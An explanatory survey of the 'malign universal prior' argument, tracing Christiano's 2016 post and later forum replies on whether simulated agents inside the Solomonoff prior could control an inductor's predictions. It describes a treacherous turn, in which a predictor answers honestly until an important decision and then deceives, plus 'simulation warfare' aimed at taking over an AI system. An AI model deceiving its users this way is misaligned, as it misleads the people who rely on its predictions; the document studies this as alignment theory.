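# The malign universal prior argument: its development from 2016 to the present

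## The universal prior and what it means to call it malign

The universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to strings of symbols before seeing any evidence. It gives higher probability to strings that short computer programs produce than to strings that only long ones produce. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a basis for induction, or predicting what comes next from what has been seen so far, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. Its advocates regard it as an ideal of prediction because a reasoner with unlimited computing power who started from it would in time learn any pattern that a computer program can generate.

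In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a blog post that the universal prior could be manipulated. Some short programs compute universes that may contain intelligent beings, and those beings might arrange events so that the program's output serves their own ends. If such programs carry enough weight in the prior, anyone who relies on it for an important decision gets a prediction those beings have chosen. Other writers have since reformulated the argument, criticized it and tried to quantify it, and they still disagree about whether it works.

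### Programs, lengths and weights

A program here is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. The machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation given the right program. It is roughly a programming language together with its interpreter, so choosing the machine is like choosing the language. The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on the chosen machine.

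Take a string *x*, say 0101. Many programs print output that begins with *x*. The universal prior adds them all up, giving each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−L(*p*))

Here L(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, and the sum runs over every program whose output begins with *x*, except those that merely add bits to a shorter program that already prints *x*. If each bit of a program is chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), so M(*x*) is the chance that the machine's output begins with *x* when it runs a random program.

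After seeing *x*, an inductor (whoever or whatever uses the prior to predict) assigns the next bit being 1 a probability of M(*x*1) divided by M(*x*0) + M(*x*1). This amounts to discarding every program whose output conflicts with the data, keeping the relative weights of the rest, and giving each possible next bit the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output it.

Suppose that just two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the shorter program has 8/9 of the total weight and the longer one has 1/9. These shares stay the same as long as both programs keep fitting the data. If their outputs differ on the next bit, the inductor gives probability 8/9 to the shorter program's prediction. Once the real bit arrives, the program that predicted it wrongly is eliminated and the other has all the weight. In the full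 prior, infinitely many programs fit any finite stretch of data, but a program thirty bits longer than another has about a billionth of its weight. Several longer programs can together weigh as much as a shorter one, as eight programs of 13 bits do with one of 10.

Programs can output probabilities instead of definite bits, which is often convenient. Sterkenburg's philosophical survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes universal prediction in this form, as a weighted mixture of predictors. Each observation multiplies a predictor's weight by the probability it had assigned to what happened. Suppose the ten-bit program gives every next bit a probability of one half, while the thirteen-bit program always gives the correct bit probability one. Each observation then halves the weight of the shorter program. After three observations the two weights are equal, and after four the longer program's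 weight is twice the shorter's. Better predictions can thus offset extra length, with each halving making up for one bit. Most of the quantitative dispute about malign priors consists of attempts to count bits of length and halvings of weight in this way.

### What the definition ignores, and what nobody can compute

The formula weights a program only by its length. A program that needs a trillion years to print its first bit gets the same weight as one of equal length that prints it at once. A longer computation can even have a shorter program. In Python, 10\*\*100 takes fewer characters than 73918264, so a loop that runs 10\*\*100 times is shorter to write than one that runs 73918264 times. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which does not fit the intuitive idea of simplicity. He proposed a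 "speed prior" that starts from the fastest way of computing the data.

It is essential to the malign prior argument that the universal prior penalizes programs for their length but not for the computation they use. A program that simulates a universe from its beginning, for as many billions of years as it takes for life to appear, is penalized only for the bits needed to specify the universe's laws, its starting conditions, and how to read an output from it. A prior that also penalized computation would heavily penalize all such programs.

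The prior's disregard of running time is also connected to why nobody can calculate it. To find M(*x*) exactly, one would have to know which programs ever print *x*. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general procedure can tell whether such a program will eventually produce output. Running more programs for longer gives a total that rises towards M(*x*), but one never knows how close it has come.

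No cleverer design could make a universal predictor computable. Sterkenburg presents a version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far and appending a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable and a universal predictor should learn it. The original predictor never does, because it never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence, so a universal predictor must be uncomputable. The malign prior argument is primarily about an ideal predictor that no one will ever run, and how much it matters for predictors that people can build is a separate dispute.

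### Dependence on the machine

Description length depends on the machine, but the difference between machines is bounded. If an interpreter for language B takes *c* bits to write in language A, then any B-program of L bits can be turned into an A-program of at most L + *c* bits by putting the interpreter in front of it. Because *c* depends on the two languages and not on the program, textbooks say that the choice of machine changes description lengths only by a constant.

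The constant can be large. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), the most widely read restatement of Christiano's argument, gives an example from code golf, the hobby of writing programs in as few characters as possible. Programs for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours, have lengths that include 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. The difference between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, so a prior based on the most favourable of these languages gives the Game of Life program 2^720 times (more than 10^216 times) as much weight as a prior based on the least favourable.

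Such differences can reverse a prediction. On an ordinary machine, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. But one can construct a universal machine on which the second sequence has the shorter program, and an inductor who uses that machine will expect a one after seeing ten zeros.

Defenders of the prior reply that the choice of universal machine stops mattering as data accumulate, because the predictions of any two universal priors converge, except on a set of sequences to which the priors themselves give probability zero. They are right about the long run, but this helps less with a decision that an inductor has to make today. If two programs have agreed on every bit so far, the data have not changed their relative weights, which are still the ones the machine assigned at the start.

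The choice of universal machine is a more serious problem when the universal prior guides actions as well as predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions by using a universal prior to predict their results. They found that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make the agent misbehave drastically, and no known theorem limits the machine's effect on AIXI's behaviour. Their bad cases come from the machine, whereas Christiano's argument does not require a rigged machine and locates the problem in the programs. The two problems are connected because beings in a simulated universe could concentrate on inductors whose machine happens to make their universe short to describe.

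### The intended program and the simulator program

"Malign" is Christiano's word. A prior is malign if agents with their own aims control its predictions at important decisions. Writers on the subject call these agents consequentialists, meaning only that they have preferences and act to satisfy them, not that they hold the ethical doctrine of that name.

The word "malign" covers weaker and stronger claims that are easy to confuse. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) takes it to mean that the prior contains adversarial agents who might attempt "acausal" attacks, which involve no physical contact between attacker and victim. Read literally, this is nearly trivial, because the sum includes every program and so includes programs with hostile agents in them. The important question is how much weight those programs have. Xu makes the much stronger claim that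 many of the programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior and will be able to do so effectively.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) describes a case in which people build an inductor and feed it bits from a sensor. The next bits will come from a person in a sealed room, who will think about some question for a year and then write down an answer. If the inductor predicts those bits well, its users can read the answer a year early, and they may act on it.

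The intended program, the kind users have in mind for these data, models the physics of the real world, finds the room inside the model and reads off what the person writes. Its length has two main parts, a description of the world and an output channel, which is the rule that turns events in the simulated world into output bits. Xu illustrates the tradeoff between them with the example of predicting what a certain person will type. A program can simulate the typist and the immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. The narrow simulation needs few bits to locate the typing but many to describe the starting state, since a room with a human being in it is complicated. The universe probably began in a much simpler state than the Earth or a room is in now, but picking out one typist from all of space and time takes a great many bits. Xu thinks the whole-universe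 program may well be the shortest of the three, with most of its length in the output channel.

A simulator program instead runs some other universe, with simple laws of its own, and reads its output from a simple place there. Its text contains no description of the sealed room or the typist. If its output matches the data, that is because inhabitants of the other universe have worked out what the data would be and put the right bits in that place. They might do so to gain the inductor's confidence and then carry out a treacherous turn, in which they predict accurately until a decision that matters and then make a false prediction to influence it.

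Until that moment the two programs print the same bits, so past data cannot distinguish them, and their shares of the weight depend only on their lengths, as in the example of the 10-bit and 13-bit programs. If the intended program is three bits shorter, it holds 8/9 of the weight between the two. The simulator can still shift the probability of an event by as much as one ninth, which is enough to matter when a decision depends on a small risk. If the simulator program is three bits shorter, the shares are reversed, and the simulators largely control the inductor's predictions. Real programs of either kind would be far longer than 13 bits, but only the difference in length matters.

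### The kinds of support, and the main texts

The case for and against rests on informal arguments, rough estimates of program lengths, and theorems about how a universal predictor behaves over long runs of data. Nobody can test the claim on the universal prior itself, because it is uncomputable. *Learning Universal Predictors*, a paper on approximating the ideal, mentions computable substitutes such as the speed prior and context tree weighting, but an experiment on one of these would show only how the substitute behaves. No real computer could faithfully simulate a universe containing a civilisation, so any approximation that fits on existing hardware leaves out both the intended program and the simulator program. The nearest thing to a measurement in the debate is the code-golf record for the Game of Life, which bears on the length of one ingredient, not on who would control the output.

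Most of the discussion has taken place on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. The main texts, several of which appear with their dates on the index page LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, are these:

- 2016: Paul Christiano's blog post makes the original argument.
- 2017: *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* looks for repairs and finds difficulties with each.
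- June 2018: X4vier (a pseudonym), *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*, offers early objections.
- July 2018: Vlad Mikulik, *Clarifying Consequentialists in the Solomonoff Prior*, separates the premise from the conclusion.
- January 2020: interstice (a pseudonym), *Clarifying The Malignity of the Universal Prior*, concerns a step that its subtitle calls "the lexical update".
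- October 2020: Mark Xu, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates the argument with examples, objections and replies.
- 2021: A long reply to Christiano's post denies that simulated beings could know or control what their program prints.
- August 2022: Charlie Steiner, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal*, disputes the importance of the conclusion.
- August 2024: nostalgebraist (a pseudonym), *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a problem that earlier critics had not made explicit.
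- November 2024: David Matolcsi, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, recasts the problem in more general terms.
- April 2025: Cole Wyeth, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reports a partial change of mind by a former sceptic.

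## Christiano's argument of 2016, step by step

In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), Christiano imagines that in 2020 some people build a camera for an AI system, collect a sequence of bits from it, condition the universal prior on that sequence, and use the resulting predictions to make economically significant decisions. He sets no limit on computing time. He expects the predictions to be very weird, and he thinks most people do not appreciate how weird.

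The post is informal prose without numbered premises, but its argument falls into seven steps.

1. The camera's data are costly to specify.
2. A simple universe that contains consequentialists costs few bits.
3. Some of its inhabitants want to influence the universal prior.
4. They work out which output channels are simplest and take control of them.
5. Through those channels they imitate the data streams on which someone bases important decisions. This is the anthropic update.
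6. No rival program that fits the data is as short.
7. After matching the data for long enough, the inhabitants make a treacherous turn.

Steps 1, 2 and 6 are claims about the lengths of programs. Steps 3, 4 and 7 concern what beings in a simulated universe would choose to do, and step 5 depends on both.

### The cost of a camera and the cost of a universe

A camera's output is not a natural quantity in physics, so a program that computes the camera's bits from physical laws has to describe how the camera turns light into bits, how it is embedded in the physical world and how it moves through space. The program also has to locate the camera. Picking one item out of a billion takes about 30 bits, and one out of a billion billion takes about 60. Christiano remarks that even picking Earth out from among the planets is somewhat complicated, and picking out one sensor on it is far more so. He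 concludes that the intended program, though much shorter than anything existing compression methods could achieve, is long enough that a shorter one could exist. The long critical reply of 2021 accepts this much of his argument.

In step 2, Christiano describes a candidate for the shorter program. It can produce consequentialists without describing an agent, by running simple laws that are hospitable to life for a very long time. Life probably appears somewhere and, if conditions allow, expands, so that at late enough times consequentialists control most of the universe. The long running time does not reduce the program's weight in the universal prior.

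Christiano thinks that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably implement rich universes of this kind. He expects the same of other simple models of computation, such as cellular automata, which include the Game of Life. The simplest sort of Turing machine has one tape and two symbols. A table defines its behaviour by listing, for each state and each symbol under the reading head, what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next (or whether to stop). There are about 21,000 such tables with two states and about 26 billion with four, so specifying one takes roughly 14 to 35 bits on a reference machine that accepts such tables as programs. Machines with more symbols or more tapes would take more bits. Christiano expects that such small machines can support life, but he does not demonstrate it.

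The program also needs an output channel. Christiano imagines something like a particular cell of a cellular automaton, sampled at a fixed frequency, which again takes only a few bits to specify. The simulator program can use whichever location is shortest to describe, whereas the intended program has to read from wherever some people happened to put a camera.

### Why the inhabitants would bother

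Christiano admits that nobody can predict what a civilisation in another universe will do. He thinks it is much easier to set a lower bound on the probability that it will do a particular thing, and humanity is one civilisation we can study from the inside. If a civilisation has a plausible motive for doing something, there is a non-negligible probability that it will do it.

Christiano suggests that the inhabitants' motive for influencing the universal prior begins when they discover that their physical laws are simple. They then know that a short program computes their universe and that their behaviour therefore affects the prior directly. If anyone elsewhere uses the prior to make decisions, whoever controls it also controls those decisions. Many consequentialists would need few of their resources for the attempt, and they would have plenty of time beforehand to simulate other civilisations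 and learn how much they could gain.

A low probability that a civilisation tries does little to weaken the argument. If one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, the simulator program needs only about ten more bits than if every civilisation did, because ten bits can pick out one case in about a thousand. Christiano thinks the real probability is much higher, and asks only that readers agree the behaviour is "not totally crazy".

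He has no model of what such beings would want, and the penalty for assuming the motive could be much larger than ten bits. If the probability of an attempt were one in 10^30, the penalty would be about 100 bits. The inhabitants also have to care about events in a universe they will never visit, enough to spend resources on them with no sign of success. Whether the simulator program would stay ahead after a penalty of ten or 100 bits depends on how large its lead is before that penalty is counted.

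### Finding the channel

By step 4 the inhabitants completely understand their own physics and initial conditions, as Christiano thinks humans probably will within the next billion years. They look at many formal languages, find the shortest description of their universe in each, and concentrate on the languages where that description is short. Then they ask how someone would extract bits from a universe like theirs, and estimate which methods are simplest and by how much.

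In a cellular automaton that starts with a single non-zero cell, reading the cell at that position would be a very simple method. Most universes would have less obvious candidates, but Christiano thinks that inhabitants with a full description of their universe could estimate the distribution accurately. They would then send their message through many of the simplest channels at once. Where two channels conflict, they could choose between them at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

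Nobody outside has to tell the inhabitants which channel is the real one. Christiano thinks a programmer who tried to signal it would waste bits and would do better to let them guess. The inhabitants also don't have to give up much of their universe, since only the few regions that are simplest to describe matter. Christiano notes that these regions might acquire a "special pseudo-spiritual significance".

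The guessing also adds to the number of bits required. If the inhabitants' efforts fit only one in a thousand of the output rules that a program might attach to their universe, singling out a program with a matching rule takes about ten more bits. The post contains no estimate of this figure and no procedure for finding the channel in a universe as complicated as ours. According to the 2021 reply, the inhabitants could not have any useful knowledge of the channel at all.

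### The anthropic update

Controlling a channel gives a civilisation no influence unless the bits it sends match data that some inductor has seen. If it sent arbitrary bits, the inductor would disregard it almost at once. So the inhabitants have to decide which data to imitate, and in step 5 Christiano explains how they choose.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* reproduces the passage in full. The inhabitants look across the universes they care about for places where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They weight each place by roughly its importance to them multiplied by the share of the prior that the inductor there assigns to the inhabitants' universe and channel. Then they pick a place at random according to these weights, predict the bits the inductor there will observe (probably by running simulations), and send those bits.

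The second factor in the weight matters because inductors can use different universal machines. Suppose one inductor faces a decision ten times as important to the inhabitants as a second inductor's, but describing the inhabitants' universe takes 20 more bits on the first inductor's machine than on the second's. The extra bits reduce the inhabitants' influence on the first inductor by a factor of about a million, so the inhabitants should give the second inductor about 100,000 times as much weight.

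Christiano calls this an anthropic update because "anthropic" reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one occupies a particular position. The inhabitants can affect only those decisions that depend on a prior in which they have weight, so they plan as though such a prior were in use. The intended program has to distinguish the camera from every other place in the universe from which one could read a string of bits, including rocks and interstellar dust, but the inhabitants choose only among streams that feed important decisions. If one stream in 2^100 feeds such a decision, they save about 100 bits. Later posts refine this account of the saving.

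The post does not address a difficulty with the search. Because the prior is uncomputable, no being inside a program can literally simulate someone using it. The inhabitants would have to reason about the prior approximately, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* bases its main objection on this limitation.

### Why imitation does well on average

To support step 5, Christiano considers all the sequences that anyone feeds into a system that uses the universal prior for an important decision. Let *q* be the distribution over these sequences, weighted by the importance of the decision. He claims that no distribution can achieve a higher average log score on these sequences than *q*, and that the simulators' share of the prior therefore tends to grow as data come in.

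A predictor's log score on a sequence is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that sequence. A predictor that gave the sequence probability 1 scores 0, one that gave it 1/2 scores −1, and one that gave it 1/1024 scores −10. Observing data multiplies a predictor's weight by the probability it gave to those data, so the score is the number of bits by which the weight changes.

Let *r* be any other distribution. The average score of *r*, over sequences drawn from *q*, minus the average score of *q* itself is

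Σ *q*(*x*) log( *r*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) )

where the sum runs over every sequence *x* of a given length to which *q* gives some probability. The natural logarithm of a number *t* is never larger than *t* − 1, and the two are equal only when *t* is 1. Put *r*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) in place of *t*, and the sum, in natural logarithms, is at most

Σ *q*(*x*) ( *r*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) − 1 ) = Σ *r*(*x*) − Σ *q*(*x*)

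The probabilities in *q* add up to 1 and those in *r* add up to at most 1, so this is never above zero. Changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies the scores by a positive constant. So no *r* scores better than *q* on average, and only *q* itself scores equally well.

For example, suppose there are two possible sequences, A and B, and *q* gives A probability 3/4 and B probability 1/4. A predictor that uses exactly these probabilities has an average score of about −0.81. One that gives each sequence probability 1/2 averages −1. One that gives A probability 0.99 averages about −1.67, because its small advantage when A occurs does not make up for its very bad score when B does.

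To get from scores to shares of the prior, we replace *r* with the universal prior *p*. If the simulators' part of the mixture predicts according to *q*, then after the data *x* its share has changed by a factor of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). The average logarithm of that factor is the same sum with the sign reversed, so it is zero or positive. The same argument applies to each bit, using its probabilities given the earlier bits, so with each new observation the logarithm of the simulators' share rises or stays the same on average.

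### What the average implies for a single inductor

The average is over all the places where someone uses the prior for an important decision. On any one data stream, some predictor does better than *q*. In the example, when A occurs, the predictor that gave it 99 percent scores about −0.01, while *q* scores about −0.42. The intended program for a particular camera is an extreme case. It gives the camera's data probability one and scores zero, while *q* gives those data a tiny probability because it has to cover every other important stream as well. The intended program has to be longer to achieve this accuracy.

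Among data streams drawn from *q*, the simulators' share falls by a factor of 1,000 or more in at most one case in 1,000. This is because the sequences for which *q*(*x*) is at most a thousandth of *p*(*x*) have a total probability of at most 1 under *p*, so their total under *q* is at most 1/1000. If the simulators consider an inductor's decision important, their share in that inductor is therefore unlikely to collapse while they are still predicting honestly.

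This guarantee covers only inductors whose data are typical of *q*, and *q* depends partly on the simulators' interests. They may give little or no attention to someone who uses the prior to predict the readings of a rain gauge. The guarantee also assumes that the simulators know *q*. If they have only an estimate, they lose, on average, the difference between the score of *q* and the score of their estimate, and a poor enough estimate would shrink their share.

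The result does not establish the share's starting or final size. A share that starts at one in a trillion and grows tenfold on average is still negligible. To show that simulators control the predictions, Christiano has to compare their starting weight with that of competing programs.

### An invented example in bits

Suppose the intended program for the camera takes 300 bits, of which 30 specify the laws and starting conditions of the real universe and 270 locate the camera and describe how to read it. Suppose 30 bits are also enough to specify a simulated universe whose inhabitants control a channel and want to influence the prior. They imitate an enormous number of important data streams, and singling out this camera's stream takes another 170 bits, so the simulator program is 200 bits long. These figures are invented for illustration.

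The two programs agree on all the data so far, so the odds are 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1, in favour of the simulators. The intended program would have almost no influence on an inductor's predictions.

Suppose the camera is replaced by a data stream in which the inhabitants have almost no interest. The intended program again takes 300 bits, but singling out the stream from everything the inhabitants imitate takes 290 bits instead of 170. The simulator program then takes 320 bits, and the odds are about a million to one in favour of the intended program. The prior could thus be malign for one inductor and harmless for another, even if both used the same universal machine and their intended programs were equally long.

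Both programs have to single out one data stream, and much of the 300 bits and the 200 bits goes to that task. In the first case the simulators have the advantage because they have fewer streams to choose from, which saves them 100 bits. If the motive in step 3 and the guesswork in step 4 required 100 bits more than the invented figures allow, that advantage would disappear.

Setting aside the part of the prior that does nothing interesting, Christiano guesses that the simulators' starting share could plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits. He calls this "an absurdly high number", and it would be, compared with the weight of a program that has to find one particular camera. He warns that the figure depends on the encoding, and he did not derive it from the length of any actual program. The post also doesn't estimate how many bits it takes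 to specify the camera or how many the anthropic update saves. He still believes the consequentialists are probably the largest part of the prior, "perhaps by far", whenever someone uses it for a meaningful decision.

### Rival programs

Programs other than the intended one could fit the data, and step 6 has to exclude them too. Christiano argues that few of them could compete with the consequentialists. If a few tens of bits are enough to specify the consequentialists, any rival has to be about as simple. It also has to make the anthropic update, since otherwise it needs all the bits required to locate the camera.

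The most serious rival to the simulators' program is one that makes the anthropic update without any agents. It would search possible universes for places where somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision, choose one, and print the data that the inductor there receives. It would gain as much as the simulators do from considering only such places. It would have no preferences, so it would never turn treacherous, and if it were shorter than the simulators' program, the prior would be benign.

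Christiano's answer is that this program would be too long, because it would have to include a description of the universal prior. That requires describing the universal machine that defines the prior in the machine's own language, which is similar to writing an interpreter for a programming language in the language itself. Christiano holds that even simple interpreters of this kind are far more complicated than the simplest universes one can write in the same language. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can learn what a universal prior is, and which versions of it people use, by doing science and studying other civilisations, so none of this has to be written into the program that runs them.

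The agentless program also needs a rule that separates important decisions from the rest, and that rule takes up bits. The inhabitants do not need such a rule, because they judge importance by their own preferences, which arose along with them.

The comparison depends on the relative lengths of the shortest description of a universal machine in its own language and the shortest description of a universe that produces a civilisation with the right interests. One can write self-interpreters for a given language and count their bits, but nobody knows the length of the shortest description of a universe with life, let alone the kind of life that step 3 requires. The 2021 reply argues that beings in a simulated universe would face much the same overhead as the rival program, because a world that organises itself into life is also inefficient.

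### The treacherous turn

Up to this point the simulators have only predicted accurately, which poses no problem for an inductor. Christiano suspects that some fraction would continue to do so indefinitely. He thinks most would have some agenda and would at some point distort their predictions to serve it. He describes this as spending some of their measure, or weight, in the prior to gain influence.

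Suppose the camera's users will build whatever design the predicted footage shows their engineers choosing next year. For months, the simulators' predictions match what the camera records. When they predict the footage that shows the design, the simulators substitute one they chose themselves. The users trust the prediction because the system has an excellent record, and they act on it before the real footage can contradict it.

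When the real footage arrives, it eliminates the programs that predicted falsely, but this does not necessarily return control to the intended program. Suppose, at the invented odds of 2^100 to 1, that 999 parts in 1,000 of the simulators' weight predicted falsely and the rest predicted honestly. The inductor gives the false prediction a probability of 99.9 percent. Afterwards the honest simulators still outweigh the intended program by about 2^90 to 1, and some of them may be waiting to predict falsely at a later decision. One falsehood may be all that the simulators want, though they cannot repeat it without limit, because each exposed falsehood permanently reduces their weight.

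### The first forum replies

Christiano presented the problem as one for AI designs that depend on the universal prior. An early forum comment on his post argued that he had underestimated the problem. The commenter wrote that any realistic AI system has to model an environment far more complex than itself, which it cannot emulate directly. Its predictions would therefore resemble those of a process that reasons abstractly about the universal prior, even if nobody wrote that prior into the design.

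The comment imagines an alien superintelligence called Mu. If an AI system has a compelling reason to believe that Mu strongly wants to simulate it, it seems rational for the system to conclude that it is probably inside Mu's simulation. The commenter thought the same would hold for any rational agent, including a fairly rational human. This version doesn't use program lengths, but it assumes that Mu exists and has a strong incentive to simulate the system, a point that step 3 of Christiano's argument treated only informally.

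The commenter also considered updateless decision theory as a possible remedy. An agent following this theory chooses the policy that works out best across all the situations it could be in, without first narrowing them down by what it has observed. Such an agent could believe it is probably simulated and still act as if it were not, because its choices matter more outside a simulation. For example, if the chance of being outside were one in 1,000 but the stakes there were a million times higher, the outside case would count about 1,000 times as much as the simulated one.

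This works for an agent that already knows what it values, but the commenter was worried about a system that still has to learn its values. One proposed method, inverse reinforcement learning, has a system infer what people want from how they behave. Mu could fill its simulation with "mumans", beings that look human but have Mu's values, and a system that took the simulation seriously would learn the wrong values from them.

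The reply to this comment conceded that the problem is likely to be a deal-breaker, for now, for any attempt to analyse an AI system formally, and that something like the universal prior plays a role in every credible proposal for working out what people value. It left open how severe the problem is and whether a deeper understanding would make it disappear.

Another participant asked why a system could not ignore the possibility of being in a simulation. Mu can tamper only with the copies it simulates, so a system in the real world that never considered Mu would learn its values from real people. The reply was that nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses to ignore. A designer would have to define formally what counts as a simulation hypothesis before a system could filter such hypotheses out. The participant accepted that they had overlooked this difficulty.

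## Clarifications from 2017 to January 2020

Between Christiano's post and Xu's October 2020 restatement, three forum posts made parts of the argument more precise. A 2017 post accepted the anthropic update of step 5 and sought an inductor that could withstand it. A July 2018 post narrowed the conclusion to particular strings, and its commenters compared the costs in steps 5 and 6. A January 2020 post split the anthropic update into two savings and examined whether one was real.

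### Repairs proposed in 2017

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from the premise that simulators can use the fact that somebody has fed their string to an inductor with a particular prior, while the universal prior itself cannot. The author thought a large enough convolutional neural network would have the same weakness, because it could simulate the Game of Life. Such a network applies one small set of learned numbers, called weights, at many positions in its input, much as the Game of Life applies one rule to every cell.

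The author first suggested letting the inductor make the anthropic update too. A "naturalized" inductor would treat itself as a physical object somewhere in the universe and predict by considering what inductors with the same data go on to see. In the invented example of a 300-bit intended program and a 200-bit simulator program, this might remove the simulators' 100-bit advantage.

It also allows a different attack, which the author called simulation warfare. Alien civilisations could guess the bits that a human inductor will have seen at an important moment, build naturalized inductors of their own, and feed them those bits followed by a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system. Suppose the aliens build 99 such inductors for every one that people build. An inductor that has seen those bits, and considers itself equally likely to be any of the 100, will give the aliens'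 message a probability of 99 percent. The attack does not depend on steps 2, 4 or 6, since the aliens need neither a short program nor a simple output channel, but they must exist, care about the outcome and guess the bits correctly.

An inductor might learn to recognise simulated people and ignore them. But the aliens could use some of their galaxies to make "zoos", the author's term for real planets like those where life evolves naturally. Nanobots there would influence what the person in the sealed room writes. On most physical Earths, the inductor would then see a message that aliens had chosen.

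Weighting inductors by importance could help, because a natural Earth influences the universe more than a zoo does. If the natural Earth counts a million times as much as each of 99 zoos, the zoos together get about one ten-thousandth of the weight. But somebody has to decide in advance which parts of the universe matter. If the importance measure overvalues a worthless region of space, the aliens can give every zoo access to it, and the odds may return to 99 to 1. Both the author and Christiano were pessimistic about getting the measure right before having a working inductor.

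The author also considered a penalty on computation, such as the speed prior, which bears on step 2. The hope was that the inductor would model only the person in the room, because the zoo hypothesis involves a large surrounding universe. The author did not expect the speed prior to work, because a program could reason abstractly about the probability that Earth is in a zoo without simulating the aliens, and such a program can be both short and fast. One commenter objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to know what message they had chosen. This objection is strong if the message could be almost anything, but weaker if a clever reasoner could work out roughly what any takeover message would contain.

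Christiano had pointed to a much harsher penalty in neural networks without weight sharing, where every step of computation needs its own weights. Running the Game of Life on 1,000 cells for 1,000 steps would require a million separately set copies of the rule. He thought these networks were probably benign. The author suggested studying whether the same reasoning could extend to some networks that share weights.

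Another commenter proposed that the designer first bring the intended program's weight into the same range as the simulators', then make the system cope with the remaining uncertainty. For the first step, the designer could let programs refer to the inductor's source code in only a few bits. A program could then find the right place in the universe by searching for a machine that runs this code. If this shortened the intended program from 300 bits to 203, against the simulators' 200, its share of their combined weight would rise from about one part in 10^30 to one ninth.

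The commenter relied on step 7 to handle the remaining uncertainty. Simulators who plan a treacherous turn have to agree with the intended program until that turn, so the inductor is uncertain mainly about later times. A system that learns people's values from their behaviour could heavily discount the times at which its hypotheses disagree. It would then learn what people are trying to achieve over the period when the hypotheses agree, but not their ultimate aims. The post's author thought this was a decent approach for designers who were content with such intermediate goals and planned to build their systems up in stages.

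### Which strings the claim concerns

The July 2018 post reduces the argument to one premise, that for some strings, a program simulating a reasoner who decides to output the string is shorter than the intended program. From this it concludes that such reasoners control most of the prior probability of those strings. It treats most of Christiano's post as an attempt to prove the premise by example, with civilisations in other universes as the reasoners.

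For example, two strings might both begin with the bits an inductor has already seen. The true string continues with what the camera will record, and the false string continues with a recording that some reasoner wants the inductor to expect. The intended program for the true string might take 300 bits. No natural process produces the false string, so a straightforward program for it might take 500 bits, while a program containing a reasoner with the right goals might take only 320. The reasoner would then make the false string 2^180 times as probable as it would otherwise be, but the true string would still be about a million times as probable as the false one.

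The author was mostly convinced of the weaker claim that reasoners distort the probabilities of some strings, but doubted that they affect most strings. The stronger claim, that the false string becomes roughly as probable as the true one, requires a reasoner whose program is about as short as the intended program. Christiano's simulated civilisations, in steps 2 to 4, are a way to get such a reasoner. The author wrote that this construction, if it works, makes the two strings comparably probable for a wide class of true strings, but did not think that consequentialists quite dominate the prior.

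In the comments, one participant said the claim concerned particular prefixes, the data an inductor has already seen when it faces a pivotal decision. Once the inductor conditions on such a prefix, programs that searched for pivotal decisions hold almost all the weight. Some of these programs would favour the true continuation and others a false one, and the participant could not say which group would be larger. Either way, the prediction would depend on what the simulators want and hardly at all on the physics of the inductor's world.

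The author's main doubt concerned step 3. Almost no one would base a decision on the true universal prior, so the simulators might have no reason to spend resources on influencing it, though perhaps a few would do so by mistake.

A commenter raised a problem with step 4. Simulated beings need time to evolve and think before they send anything, and a program that starts reading at an arbitrary late time has to specify that time. Singling out one time step from 10^60 takes about 200 bits. The commenter then noted that the program could avoid this by watching one location and starting to read when a short trigger sequence appears there, one that would rarely occur by chance. A reply added that the intended program also has to specify when to start reading, so only the difference in how many bits the two programs need for this matters.

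### The price of picking out a prediction that matters

The longest exchange under the July 2018 post was about whether the simulators save any bits. A sceptic argued that a program for a deceptive agent has to specify both the agent's capacity for deception and the prefix it targets. Since the prefix alone should take about as many bits as the true string, the sceptic concluded that the simulator program would always be longer than the intended one.

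A defender of the argument replied that the program need only describe a universe hospitable to life, as in step 2, and that the intended program must also describe such a universe. The defender added that the program does not have to contain the prefix, because the agents choose it themselves, as in step 5. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, they save about 50 bits. The sceptic accepted that the first reply greatly reduced the number of extra bits needed.

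The sceptic then disputed step 6, the claim that no rival program is as short. If predicting a string is unusually useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should give a short way to compute the string without any agents.

The defender asked how many bits it would take to specify that "people's predictions about S, using universal prior P, are very important", where S is the string. A program that spelled out P would be too long to compete, because it would have to specify which universal machine P uses. It would instead have to refer to whichever prior people use in the world that contains the string. The simulators' alternative takes the bits needed to specify a feature of a rich universe that living things can control, plus the bits needed to hit on one that they do control. The defender thought the description of importance was unlikely to take fewer bits, but admitted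 that it might, and remarked that "the entire game is in the constants".

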